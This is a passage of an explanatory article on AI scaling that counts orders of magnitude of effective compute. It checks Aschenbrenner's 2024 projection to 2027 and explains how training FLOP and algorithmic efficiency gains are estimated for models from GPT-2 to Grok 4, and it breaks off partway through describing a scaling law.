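# Counting orders of magnitude of effective compute: how much AI scaling is plausible by the late 2020s

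## What is counted, and the 2024 projection that made the count well known

Effective compute measures how much training went into an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is the number of calculations performed in training multiplied by the gains from better training methods. Both have grown by large factors for more than a decade, so the people who track them count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Forecasters use the count to estimate how capable models might be in a few years. Its best-known use was in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected that by the end of 2027 the leading models would have roughly 100,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023.

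### Operations, chips and training runs

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip, and total FLOP measures the size of a job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the field by an international group of experts, notes that "compute" can mean computing resources in general, the speed of a processor or the hardware itself. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model.

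A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. A training run adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the predictions. This work suits chips that do many calculations at once, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A cluster is a group of these chips networked closely enough to share one training run.

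In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then makes the model useful through further training on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Running the finished model, called inference, also uses FLOP for every answer. Most of the measurements behind the OOM count cover only pretraining. This simplification is less fair now than it was in 2023 because, according to the same report, improvements after January 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during inference.

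The count starts from an estimate of GPT-4's training compute, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no figure, citing competition and safety. The estimates that Aschenbrenner took from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, run from 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fivefold spread (0.7 OOM) in the starting point alone.

### Why the count uses logarithms

Orders of magnitude (OOMs) make multiplicative growth easier to add up and chart. A factor of x is log₁₀(x) OOMs, so you can multiply factors by adding their OOMs, and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line on a chart. The table converts the most common yearly growth rates.

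| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.30 | 12 months | 16x |
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 81x |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6 months | 256x |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 625x |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 10,000x |
| 100x | 2.00 | 1.8 months | 100,000,000x |

Many studies report doubling times instead of yearly factors. Dividing 3.6 by the doubling time in months gives OOMs per year, so a quantity that doubles every eight months grows by 0.45 OOM a year.

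The scale makes large differences look small. Growth of 3x a year and growth of 5x a year differ by only 0.22 OOM a year, but after four years the first produces an 81-fold increase and the second a 625-fold increase. A forecast within one OOM of the truth may still be wrong by a factor of ten in chips, electricity and money.

### What ten times more compute buys

An empirical regularity called the scaling law is a better reason than convenience to count in orders of magnitude. During pretraining, a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss measures how bad its predictions are. Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as training compute rises, provided that the developer also enlarges the model and its data sensibly. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion.

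Each multiplication of compute reduces loss by only a small proportion. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a survey of published scaling laws. In nearly all of them, when fitted in their simplest form, loss is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.05. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts loss by 11%, and cutting the remaining loss by another 11% takes ten times as much again. A developer who wants steady progress therefore has to keep multiplying compute, so it is natural to count the multiplications.

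GPT-4 was a practical test. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of its own computer code, using only the results of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was accurate across four OOMs. The fitted curve levelled off towards a floor, so the rule of equal proportional cuts applied to the part of the loss above that floor. OpenAI also forecast the share of certain programming problems that GPT-4 would solve. These forecasts were mostly accurate, though the model did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI checked its own predictions, but it had registered the programming forecasts before training finished.

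Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, but people buy models for what they can do. OpenAI conceded in the same document that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and it cited tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Any forecast that counts OOMs has to infer loss from OOMs, which has good support, and then infer what a model can do for its users from loss, which is much less secure.

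### The definition of effective compute

Suppose that a developer finds a training method that reaches last year's loss with a tenth of last year's FLOP. If the developer then spends the same FLOP as before, the new model will be about as good as one that the old method could have produced with ten times the compute. Its effective compute has risen by one OOM although not a single chip has been added. In general:

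effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated base year

The two terms add when expressed as logarithms. "Algorithmic" is used broadly to include changes to the network's design, the training procedure and, in many studies, the quality of the data.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early and clear version of the idea. It tracks how much compute was needed each year to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that began the deep learning boom in 2012. By 2018 the requirement had fallen 25-fold, while the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold. Researchers had more compute and could do more with each unit of it, so the two factors multiply to give a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. In OOMs, that is 5.5 plus 1.4, or 6.9. The paper defines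 this rise as how far the methods of 2012 would have had to be scaled up, with more compute, more data and some tuning but no other improvements, to match the models of 2018.

Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper speculative. They measured the 25-fold gain on one image task, while the 300,000-fold growth came from the largest runs of any kind, including systems that played Go and video games. Multiplying the two assumes that efficiency improved about as fast across all these tasks. They thought 25 was probably too low because it left out the value of making a capability possible in the first place.

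The fullest formal treatment for language models is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Ho and colleagues assumed that progress makes each weight and each token more effective over time. If a weight is now as effective as two old ones, and a token is as effective as three, then effective compute is six times physical compute. They used more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. They counted only pretraining.

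Effective compute is a relative quantity, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) emphasises. It exists only by comparison with a chosen level of performance, and it is harder to measure than training compute, which one can estimate from chips and time. The multiplier also need not be constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match a given improvement, and treats this gain as a function of scale. An improvement might be worth 2x in a small run and 10x in a very large one, in which case any single multiplier applies only to a particular size of run.

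The simple product is still widely used. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies two factors for growth in the stock of computing hardware, 1.5 and 2.5, by a factor of 3 for algorithms. It rounds the result, 11.25, down to tenfold growth a year, or one OOM, which is the pace Aschenbrenner assumed two years earlier.

### Aschenbrenner's count

Aschenbrenner had researched economic growth before joining OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. By September 2024 he had also founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's seminar notice *Leopold Aschenbrenner: Situational Awareness* (2024). He therefore had a financial interest in the forecast, which is a reason to check its calculations but does not make it wrong.

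The count appears in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. By AGI he meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He measured the gap in ability between two models readers already knew, then asked whether the field would make another jump of the same size. He compared GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student.

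He put the physical compute used to train GPT-2 at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4's at 3,000 to 10,000 times as much, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. The estimates he listed would strictly allow a low end of 2,000 times, or 3.3 OOMs. He then added 1 to 2 OOMs for algorithmic efficiency. The upper figure is the trend of 0.5 OOM a year over the four years between the two releases. He offered the lower figure as a conservative bound because GPT-3 was largely a scaled-up GPT-2 and GPT-4 had finished pretraining in 2022, so perhaps only two years of progress in methods separated GPT-2 from GPT-4.

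He also had some indirect evidence. GPT-4 cost users about as much per token at its release as GPT-3 had at its own, despite being far better. Running costs rise roughly with the number of weights, which under the scaling laws of the day should grow by half as many OOMs as effective compute. If running costs stayed flat, something had offset that half of the OOMs, probably better algorithms. He called this calculation naive, and it is, because prices also depend on margins and on tricks that speed up inference without helping training.

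| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess about 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

He extended both trends for the years after GPT-4. He thought two more OOMs of compute, from a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, were very likely by the end of 2027, and that three, from a cluster costing $100 billion or more, were plausible. Adding 1 to 3 OOMs from algorithms gave a total of 3 to 6 OOMs, a thousandfold to millionfold scaleup.

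Aschenbrenner's count left out a third kind of progress, which he called "unhobbling". This covers changes that unlock abilities a pretrained model already has but cannot readily use, such as post-training with human feedback, prompting a model to reason step by step, giving it tools, or wrapping it in software that lets it plan and check its work. He found these gains hard to express in units of effective compute, but guessed that they were roughly similar in size to the other two kinds. His argument still relied heavily on them, because he expected more effective compute to produce a better chatbot, and unhobbling to turn that chatbot into something like a remote colleague.

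### Checking the arithmetic

Half an OOM a year from compute and half an OOM a year from algorithms add up to one OOM a year, or 4 OOMs over what he called "the four years following GPT-4". His best guess was 5 OOMs, which is ten times as much effective compute as 4.

His central estimate of 5 OOMs requires either compute or algorithms to reach the top of its range. The midpoints of those ranges, 2.5 for compute and 2 for algorithms, add up to only 4.5. If algorithms contribute his best guess of 2, compute has to contribute 3, which would take the $100 billion cluster he called only plausible. The alternative is 2 OOMs of compute and 3 of algorithms, but he thought an algorithmic gain that large was possible only at the high end, with a breakthrough on the level of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

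The best guess of 5 OOMs looks more modest if the count starts earlier. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024), a later chapter, dates the compute trend from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. From then to the end of 2027 is five years and four months, not four years, which gives 5.3 OOMs at one OOM a year. But the projection does not use the longer period consistently. Its 2 OOMs of algorithmic progress cover only four years, and its schedule of clusters, which does start in 2022, reaches 3 OOMs only in about 2028.

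He also rounded the algorithmic rate up a little. For image recognition he relied on *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which found that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, or 0.40 OOM a year. The eight-month doubling time from Ho and colleagues is equivalent to 0.45 OOM a year. With these rates in place of 0.5, and his own 0.5 for compute, four years yield 3.6 to 3.8 OOMs, and the longer period, which adds sixteen months, yields 4.8 to 5.1. His best guess is therefore about right on the trends he cited if one counts from the end of GPT-4's training, but more than an OOM too high if one takes his four years literally.

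Aschenbrenner also wrote that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading developer in 2027 would be able to train a model of that level in a minute. Three months contain about 130,000 minutes, so the claim implies a gain of 5.1 OOMs, in line with the best guess. The training time changes tenfold with each OOM, so it would be 13 minutes with a gain of 4 OOMs, a little over two hours with 3, and less than eight seconds with 6. No one would literally finish a run in a minute, because each update to the model's weights depends on the last, and past a certain point more chips do not make the sequence go faster. The one-minute figure is best read as a description of total capacity, and Aschenbrenner allowed for this in a footnote, where he suggested that training 1,440 such models in a day might be more realistic.

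The projection's headline was that the world should expect another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which was 4.5 to 6 OOMs. The projected range starts at 3 OOMs, only half to two-thirds of the earlier jump, so the headline holds only in the upper part of the range. The earlier jump also had an advantage that could not recur. Aschenbrenner himself noted that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 went from a small experiment to a run that filled an existing data centre, whereas every later step has required building a bigger cluster first.

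### "This decade or bust"

An addendum to the chapter makes perhaps its most interesting argument, which holds even if the numbers are considerably off. Aschenbrenner had once been sceptical of early dates for AGI. Since nobody knows what AGI requires, he had reasoned, the probability of reaching it should be spread thinly over many decades, and concentrating it in the present one seemed to repeat the old mistake of thinking one's own time special. He later decided that the uncertainty is about how much effective compute AGI requires, so it should be spread evenly over OOMs instead. The probability of AGI in a given decade then depends on how many OOMs the world gets through in that decade.

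Progress through the OOMs is uneven. He expected about 5 in four years and more than 10 over the decade, whereas Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 a decade at its best. In an invented example, someone in 2020 thinks that AGI is anywhere from 0 to 20 OOMs away, with each OOM equally likely to be the decisive one. If the 2020s cover 10 OOMs, they get half of the probability, and if later decades cover 2 each, they get a tenth each. The 2020s get a larger share only because scaling is faster in that decade.

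The argument depends on growth slowing afterwards. He foresaw "a slow slog" after the early 2030s, and gave a reason for each component. Spending on a single model used to be below a million dollars, and he expected clusters of $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That is roughly the limit of what companies and economies can afford, so spending could then grow only as fast as output, at perhaps 2% a year, which is less than 0.01 OOMs. Hardware has improved quickly because designers have moved from general-purpose processors to chips specialised for AI, and from long number formats to short ones that take less work per operation. Those gains run out when the chips are fully specialised. Algorithmic progress should slow as well, because the growth in researchers and research money must slow once most of the available talent already works on AI. He was least sure of this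 last point, and named it as the main source of uncertainty about the 2030s.

He concluded that the modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, should fall late in this decade or soon after. That claim is compatible with AGI probably arriving later. If the requirement in the invented example could lie anywhere from 0 to 40 OOMs away, the 2020s would hold a quarter of the probability and each later decade a twentieth. This decade would still be by far the most likely, but the odds would be three to one against it. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the median date.

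The premise that some quantity of effective compute would be enough for AGI, whatever else happened, is also disputable. If AGI also requires an idea that more computation does not provide, or data that nobody has, then part of the uncertainty is about timing rather than compute, and the probability is again spread over more years. He conceded something similar when he wrote that progress might stall for lack of training data. He also expected that AGI, once it existed, would automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, so the predicted slowdown applies only if the scaleup fails to produce AGI. Even systems well below AGI could soften the slowdown if they made researchers more productive or increased economic growth enough to loosen the limits on spending.

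## Measuring the physical compute in a training run

The physical half of the OOM count is based on the number of operations the chips performed during training. The leading developers mostly don't disclose this number, so outsiders have to estimate it from whatever has come out about the model or the machines. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe the two standard ways to do this, which are to count the operations the model requires or to calculate from the number of chips and how long they ran.

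### Counting operations and counting chip time

When a token passes through a network, each parameter, or weight, is used in one multiplication and one addition. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts the pair as two FLOP, as chipmakers usually do when they state peak speeds. Some measuring software counts it as one, so anyone who mixes the conventions will be off by a factor of two.

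Making a prediction therefore costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Learning from the prediction costs about 4 more, because the computer has to work backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. This is where the 6 in the usual formula comes from. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The second method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

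training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling gaps in its database, gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs.

LLaMA 65B, a language model Meta released in 2023, is a good test case because Meta described both the model and the hardware. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes Meta's figures of 65 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens, and about 21 days of training on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. The first method gives 6 × (65 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For the second, an A100 has a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the usual 16-bit format, and the paper calculates a utilisation of 49.5%. Multiplying the number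 of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak speed and the utilisation gives 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP, 5% more than the first method.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the second calculation largely repeats the first. Meta reported that each chip processed about 380 tokens a second, and both the utilisation and the 21 days follow from that speed. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates would have had to guess the utilisation, and the range of 30% to 50% gives 3.5 to 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues recommended 30% for language models, which here would give an estimate about a third (0.2 OOM) too low, a tolerable error when counting factors of ten.

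Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever the parameters and tokens are public. Its count for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's 2024 models, is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on those models, allows a rough check. It reports a cluster of up to 16,000 H100s, the chip that followed the A100. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have needed about 70 days, which is a believable length for such a run.

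### GPT-4 from its chips

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or the amount of its training data, so its training compute has to be estimated from the number of chips used and how long they ran. According to secondhand reports, the cluster had about 25,000 A100s. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the run's length as 90 to 100 days.

The chips had a combined peak of 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, they could have done 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. At 30% utilisation they would have done 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50%, 3.2 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI uses 2.1 × 10²⁵, which corresponds to about 33% utilisation.

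This estimate depends on the accuracy of the reports. Epoch AI's guide names GPT-4 as an example of its least certain class of estimates, for which the nominal 90% interval runs from 31 times too low to 31 times too high. That range is surely too wide for GPT-4, since an error of that size would mean that OpenAI had used either 800 A100s or 775,000 of them over the same three months. If the reports are roughly right about the chips and the dates, the estimate is accurate to within a factor of two.

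### Why estimates of the same run differ

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. The correct parameter count for the formula is the number active for each token, because the other experts do no arithmetic for that token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for any one token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active parameters and 5.4 × 10²⁵ with the total, a gap of 1.2 OOMs. Epoch AI uses the active count, and so does *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that compares open models by training compute.

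Parameter count is a poor guide to training compute, even in dense models. In the same comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, for a total of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts its training compute at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Qwen3-8B therefore used over five times the compute with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

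Estimates based on chip time also depend on the number format. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, but chips built for them work faster, with peak speed roughly doubling each time the length halves. For the same cluster and chip time, the estimated FLOP is therefore about twice as high if one assumes 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and about four times as high with 4-bit numbers. The format does not affect estimates based on parameters and tokens. When a developer does not state the format, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit if the chips can benefit from it.

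Epoch AI also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so part of the recorded growth in FLOP is growth in lower-precision operations. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports an eightfold improvement, or 0.9 OOM, from the move to shorter number formats, alongside a twelvefold improvement in hardware efficiency over ten years. If models learn slightly less well with shorter formats, the count slightly overstates the useful compute.

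The simple formula doesn't hold for reinforcement learning, because the model first writes many attempted answers and then learns from them. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes another 6. The total for each token learned from is therefore 8 if the developer uses every token once, and more if it discards some attempts. Writing also uses chips inefficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning it gives 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, so that figure is uncertain. On most combinations of these figures, a developer that split its chip time evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning would do more of its FLOP in pretraining. Epoch AI's database also records fine-tuning, a form of post-training,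 in a separate column, so its main figure for a model may leave out some of the later work.

All these estimates cover only the final run. Developers also use compute for trial runs, for generating training data, and for models they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total research and development spending on compute at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese developers, and their totals come from stock-market filings. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy, so final runs probably made up a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Even so, the compute behind a new model may be several times the figure used in the OOM count, and at OpenAI in 2024 it may have been nearly a full OOM larger.

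When neither a closed model's design nor its training cluster is public, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve to the scores and known training compute of open models, then finds the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2.

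A model with better algorithms scores higher, so this method counts some of its algorithmic advantage as physical compute. Multiplying the result by a gain in algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute would count that advantage twice. Epoch AI reduces the problem by comparing closed models only with fairly efficient open ones. It does not use the method on reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

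### Estimates from GPT-2 to Grok 4

The table gives the main estimates, most of them from Epoch AI. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, implies the lower figure for GPT-2, and Aschenbrenner used the upper one.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs relative to GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1–4 × 10²¹ | −4.3 to −3.7 | Published estimates |
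| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | −1.8 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0 | Reported chips and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 | Test scores |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 1.2–5.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 to 1.4 | Estimated chips and duration |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 | Chips, duration and company statements |
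| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 | Scaled up from Grok 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | no figure | probably below GPT-4.5 | Indirect evidence |

GPT-4.5 has two rows because the evidence conflicts. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the low figures give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high figures give 5.6 × 10²⁶. These totals are between two and nine times the figure from test scores.

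The chip evidence looks stronger. It draws partly on satellite images of the Arizona site where Epoch AI thinks the model was trained. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, also quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who said that the company had to join several clusters and was "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times GPT-4 would be 2.1 × 10²⁶, near the middle of the range, although he may have meant effective compute. If the larger figure is right, GPT-4.5 scored worse on tests than expected for a run of its size.

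The compute estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, has a similar problem. Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and calls it the largest known run. In another study, Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and on public statements from xAI that it described as often vague. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, that much chip time yields only 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ would have required either 57% utilisation or doing some of the work with 8-bit numbers.

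The training mix makes the higher figure harder to reach, because reinforcement learning usually has lower utilisation than pretraining. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The headline figure for the largest run on record may therefore be too high, though by less than 0.2 OOM on these numbers.

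### A fivefold increase each year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The trend covers models that were among the five largest when they were released, so it describes the biggest training runs, which did not necessarily produce the best models.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to May 2024, shows how the figure arises. It took language models that were among the ten largest at release and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of their training compute over time. A single line from 2017 onwards rose by about 10x a year. A line with one bend, in about June 2020, fitted better and rose by 5.0x a year after the bend, with a wide interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. Epoch AI thinks language models, which had started small, had by then caught up with the largest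 AI systems of other kinds and could from then on grow only as fast as the frontier.

The estimated growth rate depends on the date of the bend and the form of the curve. A curve that allowed a sudden jump in 2020 fitted about as well and gave growth of 6.7x a year afterwards. Epoch AI also extrapolated from GPT-3 and found that growth of 4x to 5x a year would have put the largest model of March 2023 at 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes its estimate for GPT-4. This test is weaker than it sounds because GPT-4 was among the models used to estimate the growth rate. A projection using only the data available before GPT-3 would have had to allow for growth of anywhere from 3x to 7x a year.

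Epoch AI found that compute grew after 2018 because the number of chips in frontier runs rose by 1.7x a year, the length of the runs by 1.5x and the speed of each chip by 1.4x. Utilisation may also have risen by 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had usable data. Runs cannot keep getting longer at this pace, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it is released. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that frontier models would reach around 2027.

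The largest runs have grown a little more slowly than the headline trend. Training compute grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in just over five years, or 4.2x a year. From GPT-4 to Grok 4 it grew 24-fold in 28 months, or 3.9x a year (3.3x with the lower figure for Grok 4). Comparing two models is cruder than fitting a line to many, but 3.3x to 3.9x is 0.5 to 0.6 OOM a year, so the largest runs were keeping up with the 0.5 OOM a year that Aschenbrenner assumed.

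### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

Up to GPT-4, each numbered GPT model took very roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. If that pattern had held, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 used even less than GPT-4.5, which had come out only six months earlier. OpenAI has confirmed no figures for either model, so this is an inference, but Epoch AI was confident about which model used less.

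Developers used to spend little on post-training, typically about a hundredth of what they spent on pretraining. From around September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still match the old performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training with the new methods matches spending $200 million and $2 million with the old ones. The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies with the test.

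This explains how a smaller run could produce a better model, but OpenAI could have improved performance further by applying the new methods to a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training at that scale requires many experiments and a large stock of suitable problems, and each experiment takes longer on a bigger model. Anthropic's models were also outperforming OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an Anthropic model and had regarded this as a disaster. OpenAI therefore had good reason to focus on improving a smaller model quickly.

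The episode is a reason not to infer a model's training compute from its generation. Aschenbrenner's comparison of jumps between generations made sense while the newest model was also the largest. Epoch AI notes that, in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. At 5x a year, compute would have grown by a factor of 56 over the same period. The best models were no longer the ones trained with the most compute, so a forecast has to state whether it is about the best models or the largest runs.

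Post-training compute was growing by perhaps 10x every four months, so Epoch AI expected it to go from a hundredth of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months. After that, scaling post-training further would require a larger training run overall, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It also said that a shortage of good data or of problems to train on might keep runs smaller for longer.

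### How much anyone has observed since 2025

Estimates of individual runs become scarce after mid-2025. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it thinks took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and the newest entries date from about then. Several of these, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure because the method of estimating compute from test scores doesn't work for reasoning models. Epoch AI calls Grok 4 the largest known run in a summary that links to data from July 2026. But the data centre that the summary names as the largest has since been overtaken, so the claim about Grok 4 may be out of date too.

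Neither the list nor the summary has an estimate for a closed model released in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page of the institute's research on the subject, has the same gap. The 2026 studies it lists cover chip sales, data centres, spending and running finished models. One measures how quickly GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 respond to long inputs, but none of the listed titles concerns how much compute either model took to train.

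In these published estimates, the observed part of the trend therefore ends with Grok 4 in July 2025, and even that figure is based on vague company statements. Anything later is inferred from the size of clusters. Epoch AI's own numbers fit this reading. It says training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, that growth would take 5.7 years, so a count from the start of 2020 would end in the autumn of 2025.

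Cluster sizes do show that the trend could have continued. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest known data centre has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, it could do a run of that size in a little over three months. A run two OOMs above GPT-4, the low end of Aschenbrenner's range for 2027, would take it about six weeks, and a run three OOMs above GPT-4 would take more than thirteen months.

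But a developer that can afford a record training run may not attempt one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Yet the final training run for its 2025 flagship model was probably smaller than the one for the previous flagship.

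## Measuring gains from better training algorithms

With better training methods, a smaller training run can produce a better model. The algorithmic half of the OOM count measures how quickly these methods improve. Researchers have to infer the rate by comparing models of different ages, and their estimates range from about 1.6x to about 60x a year. Over four years, the lowest rate would add 0.8 OOM and the highest would add 7. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the estimates measure.

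### One performance level, two dates

The basic method is to choose a level of performance and find the least training compute needed to reach it at two dates. If a certain score takes 10²⁴ FLOP this year and 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP next year, algorithmic efficiency has risen 3x, or 0.48 OOM. Applying that 3x to a developer that still uses 10²⁴ FLOP next year assumes the same proportional reduction in compute at a higher level of performance, which nobody has yet observed.

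The measured gain depends on the performance level chosen as the target. In Hernandez and Brown's study, the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or 0.23 OOM a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made algorithms look less important, because early methods could have reached it with a little more compute. With a very hard target, early methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute, and algorithms would appear to account for nearly all the progress.

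*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* reduces this problem by fitting one statistical model to many image classifiers of different sizes, dates and accuracies. It estimates that the compute requirement halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, or between 0.14 and 0.90 OOM a year. The best-known estimate for language models uses the same approach.

### A scaling law with the year in it

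Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of English text, two of them from Wikipedia. About 231 of the models had a known size, amount of training data, publication date and perplexity. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, so that near-identical models would not count too heavily.

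They started from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below. The second term is the error that comes from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data. Ho and colleagues let both errors shrink with the year of publication, Y, counted from a reference year, Y₀:

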